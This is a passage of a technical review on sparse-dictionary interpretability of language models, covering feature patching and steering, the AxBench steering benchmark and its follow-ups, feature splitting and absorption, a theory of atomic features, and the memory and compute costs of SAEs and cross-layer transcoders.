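**Iterative patching** includes the indirect effects within the range. It changes the feature, recalculates the next layer's features from the edited activity, decodes them and repeats this up to the end of the range. It then puts the resulting residual stream back into the model. Double counting does not arise in the same way, because the CLT's reconstruction replaces the MLPs' responses, but each round of encoding and decoding can add errors to the next. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing an attribution graph, because fewer indirect effects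 make it easier to tell which connection they are testing.

The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers set transcoder features in open models to any value. It supports both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, for models including Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and GPT-OSS.

Zeroing CLT features often has too little effect to change the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore frequently multiply them by −1 or a more negative number. Multiplying by −1 changes a feature's activity twice as much as zeroing it does. When they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, and they describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc.

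The researchers scaled features by a factor of −1 to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size when it adds 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to itself would explain the last digit of 8, but the same pattern did not hold when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9. The model then answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would suggest 92. The interventions support the division into two paths, but the researchers could not predict the exact wrong answer from the attribution graph.

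## How well feature steering works

Golden Gate Claude shows how strongly one feature can change a model's answers, but it is a hand-picked example. Anyone who wants to control a model also needs to know how often steering with an ordinary feature has the intended effect, and whether prompting the model works better.

### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each model. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the features in Gemma Scope, Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2, so each concept was already the label of a feature.

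The evaluation has two tasks. In detection, a method must distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that do not. In steering, the model answers an ordinary request, usually unrelated to the concept, and the method must bring the concept into the answer without spoiling the answer.

For the steering task, they took ten requests per concept from a public collection and tried 14 strengths. They used five of the requests to find the best strength for that concept and the other five to test it. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it included the concept (C), whether it was related to the request (I), and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

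3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same ratings for Gemma-2-9B. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the reader to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. With a China feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. It got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the request, so its score was 0, although the ordinary average of the ratings is 1.

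The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer rated 1 on every point. SAE features averaged 0.165, so at most about one answer in six scored above zero.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and simple vectors

For prompting, the researchers had another language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the request. The fine-tuning methods in the table, LoRA and LoReFT, train a small number of extra parameters on 72 example answers that contain the concept. The difference of means, a simpler method, subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it, and uses the result as a steering vector. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction from labelled examples by training it to detect the concept and steer the model towards it at the same time.

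The detection column shows the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text that contains the concept above a randomly chosen text that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering, average | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 | Detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
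| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that detects best | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat the labelled SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win, and the difference of means beat the SAE feature on 58.7%. Fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.676, but the researchers could do this for only 20 concepts on the smaller model.

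The last three rows show that detecting a concept well does not ensure steering toward it well. Using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature. A good detector may respond to signs of a concept that have little effect when added to the model's activations.

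Poor labels may explain part of the SAE's low score. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. If a label is wrong, the feature fails because it is tested on a concept it doesn't represent, while the other methods train on examples of the labelled concept. On the smaller model, the researchers also had to use dictionaries trained on the base version, because none existed for the instruction-tuned one.

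The type of edit also affects the scores. Those in the table come from adding the decoder vector. When the researchers instead clamped the feature, as Templeton and colleagues did, the average fell from 0.165 to 0.088. Low clamping values affected the answers in much the same way as high ones, which the researchers describe as odd and do not explain.

None of these problems seems large enough to account for prompting's lead of more than five to one. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison favours prompting in one respect, because developers train these models to follow instructions. But that advantage is relevant to a developer choosing a method for such a model. The supervised methods are also cheap, with training examples costing less than a cent per concept. Their main disadvantage is that someone must name the concept first, whereas a dictionary can find concepts that nobody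 thought to look for.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

In the first major reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute poor steering results to the choice of features. They argue that many features mainly detect something in the input and have little effect on the output, so we should not expect those features to steer well. They define separate scores for a feature's input and output roles.

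The input score takes the tokens on which a feature is most active and gives the share that also appear among the 20 tokens the feature most promotes. The output score measures what happens when the feature is turned up strongly on a neutral opening, "In my experience,". Among the same 20 promoted tokens, let r be the rank of the one the model now considers most likely, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then

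P = (1 − r/|V|) p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it. A feature that makes one of its own tokens the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, scores about 0.8. On average, the calculation took six seconds per feature on one graphics processor and needed no examples of the concept.

A feature in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and appears to promote it as well, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it at low and medium strengths had no clear effect. At a high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", because the feature gave later layers information about the word just read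 rather than the word to write next.

Arad and colleagues measured 100 random features in every layer of the two Gemma models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both, and those that did often promoted a word that follows their top token instead of the token itself. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

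Dropping features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of promoted tokens in the steered text. That test is partly circular, because the output score is also based on whether steering makes those tokens likely. The ratings from AxBench are a better check, because a separate model judges the whole answer. The researchers applied them to Gemma-2-9B with these results:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
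|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Their filtered features score about 1.9 times as high as their unfiltered ones at layer 20 and about 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe compares the filtered features with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported.

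The higher starting point probably comes from changes to the test. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, chose different requests, and averaged each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean for each answer separately. Suppose one answer mentions the concept but ignores the request, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get zero. If the ratings are averaged first, they become 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2, although neither answer both mentions the concept and follows the request.

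Filtering also changes which concepts the average covers. The scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 include all 500 concepts at each layer, but the filtered SAE score leaves out every concept whose feature had a low output score. In the random sample, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. A user who needs one of the missing concepts would have to find another feature or use another method. The output score takes little compute and helps users avoid features that will not steer the model, but these results do not show that SAEs match supervised methods.

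### Steering with human tags

In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reached higher scores by selecting features that matched the tags people had given to Stack Exchange posts. On several of the site's forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. The features still did worse than prompting.

The three studies used the same kind of ratings, but their procedures differ in ways that affect the comparison:

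| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 Neuronpedia labels per layer | The same labels, without those of low-scoring features | The best-matched Stack Exchange tags |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Edit | Adding | Adding | Clamping |
| Requests per concept | 10 | 10, from different collections | 20 |
| Choice of strength | Separate for each concept | Separate for each concept | Separate for each concept |

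Jørgensen and Hansen say the original benchmark used a single strength for all features, and they present setting a separate strength for each feature as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best strength for each concept, so separate strengths cannot explain the difference in scores.

A more likely reason is that tags such as "baseball" and "dinosaur" are easier to work into an answer than many of Neuronpedia's labels. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with the original concepts. The LoRA score comes from the original paper, which tested LoRA on the harder concepts. Nobody has shown how LoRA would score on the tags, so the apparent tie is not a direct comparison.

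There is also good evidence that choosing better features contributed. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the features' Neuronpedia labels and got results close to the original benchmark's, so their version of the test was not much more lenient overall. The features they selected beat random ones even when both sets kept their Neuronpedia labels. On the concept rating alone, the selected features came close to prompting, which suggests that most of the remaining gap in the overall score comes from damage to the rest of the answer.

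The output score made only a modest difference to these results, perhaps because features whose activity closely matches a topic over whole posts can already make a model write about it. However, the same researchers could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with this procedure and the dictionaries available for that model.

They also found that the judge made mistakes. A cavalry feature led the model to replace a chicken with a horse in the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat", and a feature for Spain led it to write a comment in Spanish. The judge rated the concept zero in both cases. Such errors lower the scores for indirect effects, which steering may produce more often than prompting does.

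### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Researchers often judge dictionaries by how well a language model can label their features. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also predicts how well a dictionary steers. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how accurately a language model could use the labels to predict which texts activate the features. They then steered with 100 of the features and scored the results using the AxBench ratings.

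To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

τ is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 90 dictionaries, τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means the dictionary with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

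The relationship was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 where about 50 features were active per token. It was slightly negative where 520 or 820 were active, but each of these groups had only 15 dictionaries and the estimates are very uncertain.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only features that strongly affect the model's predictions, and τ was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense because the label score depends on when a feature is active, not on what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch for individual features.

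Given this finding, a developer choosing a dictionary for steering should test how well it steers. The finding is about averages for whole dictionaries, so an individual feature with a clear label may still steer well.

To find the features with strong effects, the researchers used a measure they call Δ token confidence. In its best-performing version, it looks only at the probability p of the model's most likely next token:

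ΔC = −ln p(with steering) + ln p(without steering)

If turning up a feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, −ln p falls from 1.61 to 0.51, so ΔC is 0.51 − 1.61 = −1.10. Features with a large change in either direction are candidates for steering. ΔC doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely, so it can identify influential features but can't show whether their influence matches their labels.

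| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports that its new measure improves on the output score by an average of 52.52%. That number matches the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Dividing one method's scores in the table by the other's gives smaller improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The researchers also tried several groups of features for each dictionary and kept the group that steered best, which may inflate the result. With one dictionary design on Gemma-2-9B, the new measure did worse than the output score, at 0.143 compared with 0.389.

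Both ways of selecting features clearly help, but the best average in the table, 0.399, is less than half of prompting's score in the original benchmark, which used different concepts.

### Combining features and building new vectors

A single feature may also be too narrow. Larger dictionaries often split a concept among several features, so turning up one may produce only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests the common practice of ranking features by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour and steering with the top few. Across several tasks and steering methods, this ranking did not pick the most effective set of features. Features whose directions were close to that of a linear probe for the behaviour were about equally effective for steering, which suggests adding related features that the ranking missed.

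Chalnev and colleagues use the dictionary to measure what steering vectors do, rather than steering with a feature's decoder vector. Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), first tests different steering vectors by adding each one to the model, generating text, and running that text through the unsteered model and the dictionary. The change in each feature's average activation shows how the vector changed what the model wrote about, including any unintended effects.

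They did this for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger dictionary, and set the strength of each so that it harmed the model's predictions by the same amount. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the changes y from any steering vector v:

y = vM + b

Here M is a matrix with one column for each feature, and b holds the changes that occur whatever the vector. To steer towards feature j, they use

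s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

The first term is the direction that the formula predicts will raise feature j the most. The second removes a direction associated with changes that all steering causes. The formula accounts for side effects on other features only indirectly. A vector that disrupts the model a lot reaches the allowed level of harm at a low strength, so in the data it has less effect on the target feature and appears less useful.

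The team tested the method on nine topics and styles, including London, weddings, anger and French, by having the base version of Gemma-2-2B continue the words "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated the text for topic and coherence, and the team multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1. The table gives the average of the best score for each topic. These scores can't be compared with those from AxBench because the scale and task are different.

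| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector of the matching feature | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Difference of means | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |

Much of the improvement from SAE-TS on the smaller model comes from the London topic, where it scored 0.538, compared with 0.048 for the difference of means and 0.006 for the decoder vector. Steering with the decoder vector did not make the model mention London even at high strengths. On the larger model, the difference of means scored higher than SAE-TS on four of the nine topics and tied with it on a fifth.

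Some of the gain may also come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The second term of the formula raised the coherence rating even when the team used it without a target, and it made the model write more proper nouns. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may rate text with more proper nouns more highly. Still, the results for London are too large to explain this way, and they show that a dictionary can help with steering even when its own directions are not useful for it.

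### What else steering changes

Choosing a steering strength means compromising between expressing the concept and keeping the answer relevant to the request. In Wu and colleagues' tests, every steering method made answers less relevant as the strength increased. In the earlier layers they tested, very strong steering eventually made the concept less present too.

The AxBench ratings probably understate the damage, because they do not cover accuracy. Arad and colleagues told their judge to rate only whether an answer is on the topic of the request, regardless of how informative it is. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature for birds and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model wrote that he started life as a plain-looking bird and grew up among finches in Argentina. The judge still gave the answer 1 out of 2 for following the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering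 "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in production.

In October 2024, Anthropic tested the side effects of steering with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias. Moderate steering could change the model's bias scores without much loss of general ability, but it often also affected behavior outside a feature's apparent subject. For example, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias also increased bias about age. The text that activates a feature therefore did not reliably predict the effects of steering with it. A few features, including one for neutrality, reduced several kinds of bias at once.

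O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini safer by amplifying features connected with refusal. The model became better at refusing harmful requests, even when users tried to persuade it over several turns. But it also did worse on general benchmarks, including on harmless questions unrelated to refusal. This is a serious drawback, since most users ask harmless questions and would get worse answers.

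One reason may be that clamping also activates the feature in harmless text. Multiplying the feature's activation instead would avoid this, but could not help with a harmful request that fails to activate the feature.

SAE-TS predicts how a steering vector will change features across the whole dictionary, so researchers can look for side effects before using the vector. But Chalnev and colleagues found that some of the largest changes were in very common features with no clear meaning, which makes the predictions hard to interpret. Even a well-targeted vector can go wrong if it is too strong. At high strengths, their London vector made the model write almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

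Results can also depend on details that have little to do with the concept, such as the layer and the prompt. In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's kind of steering on Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic effect, but it was fragile, and they had trouble telling apart features with similar themes. This is consistent with the difficulty Jørgensen and Hansen had with the same model.

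### One vector, four behaviours

These methods all assume that a direction has roughly the same meaning at every strength, so that increasing the strength produces more of the same effect. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail completely. Hewitt trained a single steering vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steers the model towards a different task, and only that task. For example, adding α₁v might steer it towards writing with negative sentiment.

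In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task. If the vectors' effects added up, adding the vectors should have produced both behaviours.

These experiments contradict two common assumptions about how models represent concepts: that a longer vector means the same concept is present more strongly or with more certainty, and that adding vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt accepts that steering by adding vectors often works well and that some directions may fit these assumptions, but argues that researchers should not take the assumptions for granted.

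The experiments show that such directions exist in a model, not that they are common among dictionary features. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically as counterexamples, whereas a dictionary learns its directions from the model's ordinary activity. Hewitt argues that SAE directions aren't clearly more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that rules out the counterexamples. That is a reasonable request, but the difference in training still matters somewhat, because such a direction should be harder to find by accident than by training for it.

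Even so, the result weakens a common way of interpreting features. A researcher turns a feature up until something interesting happens, often far above its natural range, and takes the effect as evidence of what the feature represents. If a direction can have different effects at different strengths, the experiment supports a conclusion only about the strength tested. Choosing the strength that best fits a label, as AxBench does for each concept, makes this problem worse, because a feature can match its label at one strength and do something else at others.

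A more convincing test would steer at several strengths, including values the feature reaches in ordinary text, and check whether the effect grows steadily or changes in kind. Zeroing the feature where it is naturally active gives separate evidence about its usual role. Researchers who steer with a group of features need to test the group itself, since its combined effect may differ from the sum of the individual effects.

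## What the tools need on large models

Dashboards, attribution and steering work only with features that the dictionary contains, so a researcher studying a concept in a large model needs a dictionary with a feature for that concept. The researcher also needs enough memory and computation to train and run the dictionary.

### How much a dictionary covers

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

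| Features | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. Some of the "dead" features may just be rare. A feature that activates on average once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million.

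Better training has since made dead features less common. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports a negligible number in almost all of its dictionaries, which have up to about 131,000 features each. The team used a method from Gao and colleagues that adds a loss term that trains dead features to predict the reconstruction error. For *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo and colleagues trained three dictionaries with about a million features each, and every feature was active at least once. Their sample of 1.5 billion tokens made this test much easier to pass than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

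Even a dictionary with 12 million live features leaves out much of the information in a model. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. To look for matching features, Templeton and colleagues gave the model each borough's name and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote labels for these features, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the borough. In this dictionary, their largest, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

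Common concepts are more likely than rare ones to have their own features. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three sizes of dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. As a rough estimate, then, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

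The computation needed to train a dictionary grows faster than the number of features in it. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times during training, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features. The work per token grows in the same proportion, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computation. This estimate extends a trend from three dictionaries well beyond their sizes, and a more efficient design might need less.

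A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone searching for a single New York City feature to ablate or steer with would not find one.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries add features for rarer concepts. They also divide existing features into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has one San Francisco feature, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven narrower ones. The two larger dictionaries also add a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, where the smallest has nothing similar.

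Splitting can come with absorption, where a narrower feature takes over from a general one. The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Suppose the model represents mathematics and algebra with two directions of length 1 at right angles, d_m and d_a, and its activity on a passage about algebra is

x = d_m + d_a

A dictionary with a feature for each direction reconstructs x exactly with two activations of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2λ. A dictionary whose algebra feature points along the sum of the two directions also reconstructs x exactly, but with one activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Training will tend to produce the second dictionary, in which the mathematics feature is inactive on algebra. A penalty on the number of active features has the same effect.

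*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting and absorption more generally from the training objective. It finds that dictionary learning keeps two features separate when turning one off leaves the other's range of values unchanged. A general concept and a special case of it, such as mathematics and algebra, fail this condition because algebra must be absent whenever mathematics is.

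Absorption affects dashboards, attribution and steering. The mathematics feature's dashboard shows only text where the feature is active, so it looks normal. On a prompt about algebra, the feature is inactive and its attribution is zero, although the mathematics direction may matter a lot to the answer. Zeroing the feature does not remove the part of that direction contained in the algebra feature.

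### Error that remains as dictionaries grow

Allowing more active features per token reduces the reconstruction error, but slowly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured the error of 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. One SAE for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features and 38 active per token, left 22.6% of the variance unexplained. A version with 76 active per token left 18.6% unexplained.

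Rare concepts could account for part of the remaining error. In many collections, the nth most common item appears about 1/n as often as the most common one, a pattern called Zipf's law. Templeton and colleagues suggest that this pattern may explain their frequency rule. Suppose a model has a billion concepts that follow this law, and a dictionary covers the most common ones first. With a million live features, the concepts left out would account for about 32% of all occurrences, and with 12 million, still about 21%.

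The rest of the error may not be a sum of feature directions, in which case adding more features of the same kind would not remove it efficiently. McDougall and colleagues list two related open problems for users of their dictionaries: measuring how much SAEs miss and how much it matters, and finding the "dark matter" of truly nonlinear features. Until someone can separate the two kinds of error, it is hard to predict how much a larger dictionary would help.

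### The atomic theory

Splitting makes it unclear whether dictionary features belong to the model or result from the chosen dictionary size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there are real features, which they call atoms, and that larger dictionaries find more of them.

If a model's activity is exactly a sum of dictionary features, with at most K active on any input, and the inputs are varied enough, then provably no other dictionary can describe the activity as efficiently. A smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

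Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct the activity only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained dictionary with m features still finds the most common atoms. It recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here p_i is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that common concepts get features first.

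The guarantee is weak, however. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Under Zipf's law, frequencies fall too slowly for the paper's formula to apply. Simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger share of atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on 90 million texts, and counted two features as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The median for principal component analysis, an older way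 of finding directions, was 1%.

The theory also explains splitting as a stage that ends when the dictionary is large enough. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has room for one feature, it learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn all three atoms, so the general feature returns.

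Something similar happened to a feature for the prefix "a". The table gives the share of examples on which the feature was active for each of four longer prefixes.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

But Peng and colleagues had allowed 32 active features per text in the two smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they raised the limit to 128 in the smaller ones, the general feature no longer disappeared. Much of the splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active features, rather than from the dictionary's size.

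These results weaken the view that dictionaries only become finer as they grow, but they do not settle the question for the tools in use, which are mostly applied to the residual stream or the MLPs of models that generate text. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. They also predict that the sparsity penalty in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries was too high, and that the features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature have similar directions because each contains the same San Francisco atom. Nobody has yet tested these predictions by training a dictionary on that model with a lower penalty. The roughly 30% of features without a match in every larger dictionary also need an explanation.

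### Memory

An SAE with m features on activity of width d has md encoder weights and md decoder weights, plus a relatively small number of biases. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has a width of 3,584. A dictionary with 131,072 features for one layer therefore has

2 × 131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 0.94 billion

weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.9 GB, about a tenth of what the model itself needs. Dictionaries of this size for all 42 layers would take up 79 GB. A single dictionary with a billion features would need about 14 terabytes.

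Cross-layer transcoders need far more memory because of their extra decoder vectors. In a model with L layers, a feature in the first layer has L decoder vectors, one in the second has L − 1, and so on. With n features per layer, the number of weights is

L·n·d + ½L(L + 1)·n·d

where the first term is for the encoders and the second for the decoders. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers of width 2,304, a dictionary with 16,384 features per layer compares as follows with separate transcoders for each layer.

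| | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | 0.98 billion | 0.98 billion |
| Decoder weights | 0.98 billion | 13.25 billion |
| Total | 1.96 billion | 14.23 billion |
| Memory at 16 bits | 3.9 GB | 28.5 GB |

The CLT has more than five times as many weights as the model it describes. In a model with L layers, it is (L + 3)/4 times as large as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, so the gap widens in deeper models. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers of width 5,120, and its *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries have 81,920 features per layer. One set of these SAEs has about 54 billion weights. A CLT with as many features would have about 900 billion weights and take up 1.8 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

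This comparison makes CLTs look worse than they are, because a CLT needs fewer features to perform equally well. Ameisen and colleagues found that with the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

Training a dictionary takes more memory than using one. For every weight, the program must store the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. If all four numbers have 32 bits, training the Gemma-2-2B CLT above needs 228 GB before the program processes any text. A single H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB of memory.

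The solution is to divide the features among processors. Each processor calculates what its features contribute to the reconstruction, and the program adds up the results. *CLT-Forge* reports that this uses much less memory per processor than the more common approach of copying the whole dictionary to each one and dividing up the text. The drawback is that the processors have to exchange data, and in Ameisen and colleagues' work, using a CLT multiplied the amount by the number of layers in the model.

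### The computation and storage that training takes

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computation for two CLTs:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

Training a CLT takes about six operations per weight for each token, and the smaller CLT has about 65 billion weights. Training the larger one takes 18 times as much computation because it has more features, wider vectors and more layers, and trains on three times as much text.

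Most of this computation is unnecessary in principle, because nearly all features are inactive on any one token and contribute nothing to the reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues used a version of sparse kernels, programs that skip inactive features, to make the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. *CLT-Forge* switches to a similar method during training, once so few features are active that it is faster.

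*CLT-Forge* reports training a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours, which is within reach of many university groups.

Storage can be as much of an obstacle. Training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP for every token, and saving them avoids rerunning the model. For the Llama CLT, they would have taken about 20 terabytes. The library reduced this to about 4 terabytes by storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the files, though the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%. According to McDougall and colleagues, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights to produce the Gemma Scope 2 collection.

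### What each tool needs after training

Most researchers download a dictionary, so what matters to them is the cost of using it. The table assumes that the dictionary already exists.

| Task | Runs of the model | Dictionary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboards | Forward passes over millions of tokens | The whole encoder, and the decoder for lists of promoted tokens |
| Attribution to one output | One forward and one backward pass | The whole encoder, and the decoder vectors of active features |
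| Attribution graph | One forward pass, and one backward pass per target node | The encoders of every layer, and the decoder vectors of active features |
| Clamping one ReLU feature | The ordinary forward pass | That feature's weights |
| Clamping one TopK feature | The ordinary forward pass | The whole encoder, and one decoder vector |

**Dashboards** need a pass over a corpus, but one pass covers every feature. For the Gemma-2-9B dictionary above, encoding a token takes about 0.94 billion operations, compared with roughly 18 billion for the model. The results must be stored in sparse form, because saving all 131,072 activations at 16 bits would take 262 KB per token, or 2.6 terabytes for 10 million tokens. If 100 features are active per token, saving only their indices and activations takes about 600 bytes per token, or 6 GB in total. *CLT-Forge* saves less by keeping only the strongest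 examples of each feature as it goes.

Larger dictionaries also need a larger corpus. Finding 20 examples of a feature that is active once in 12 million tokens would take about 240 million tokens. Neuronpedia pages that draw on about 3 million tokens would usually have no examples of such a feature.

**Attribution** for a single output takes the same number of passes regardless of dictionary size. After the backward pass, the program computes one dot product for each active feature, which takes almost no time.

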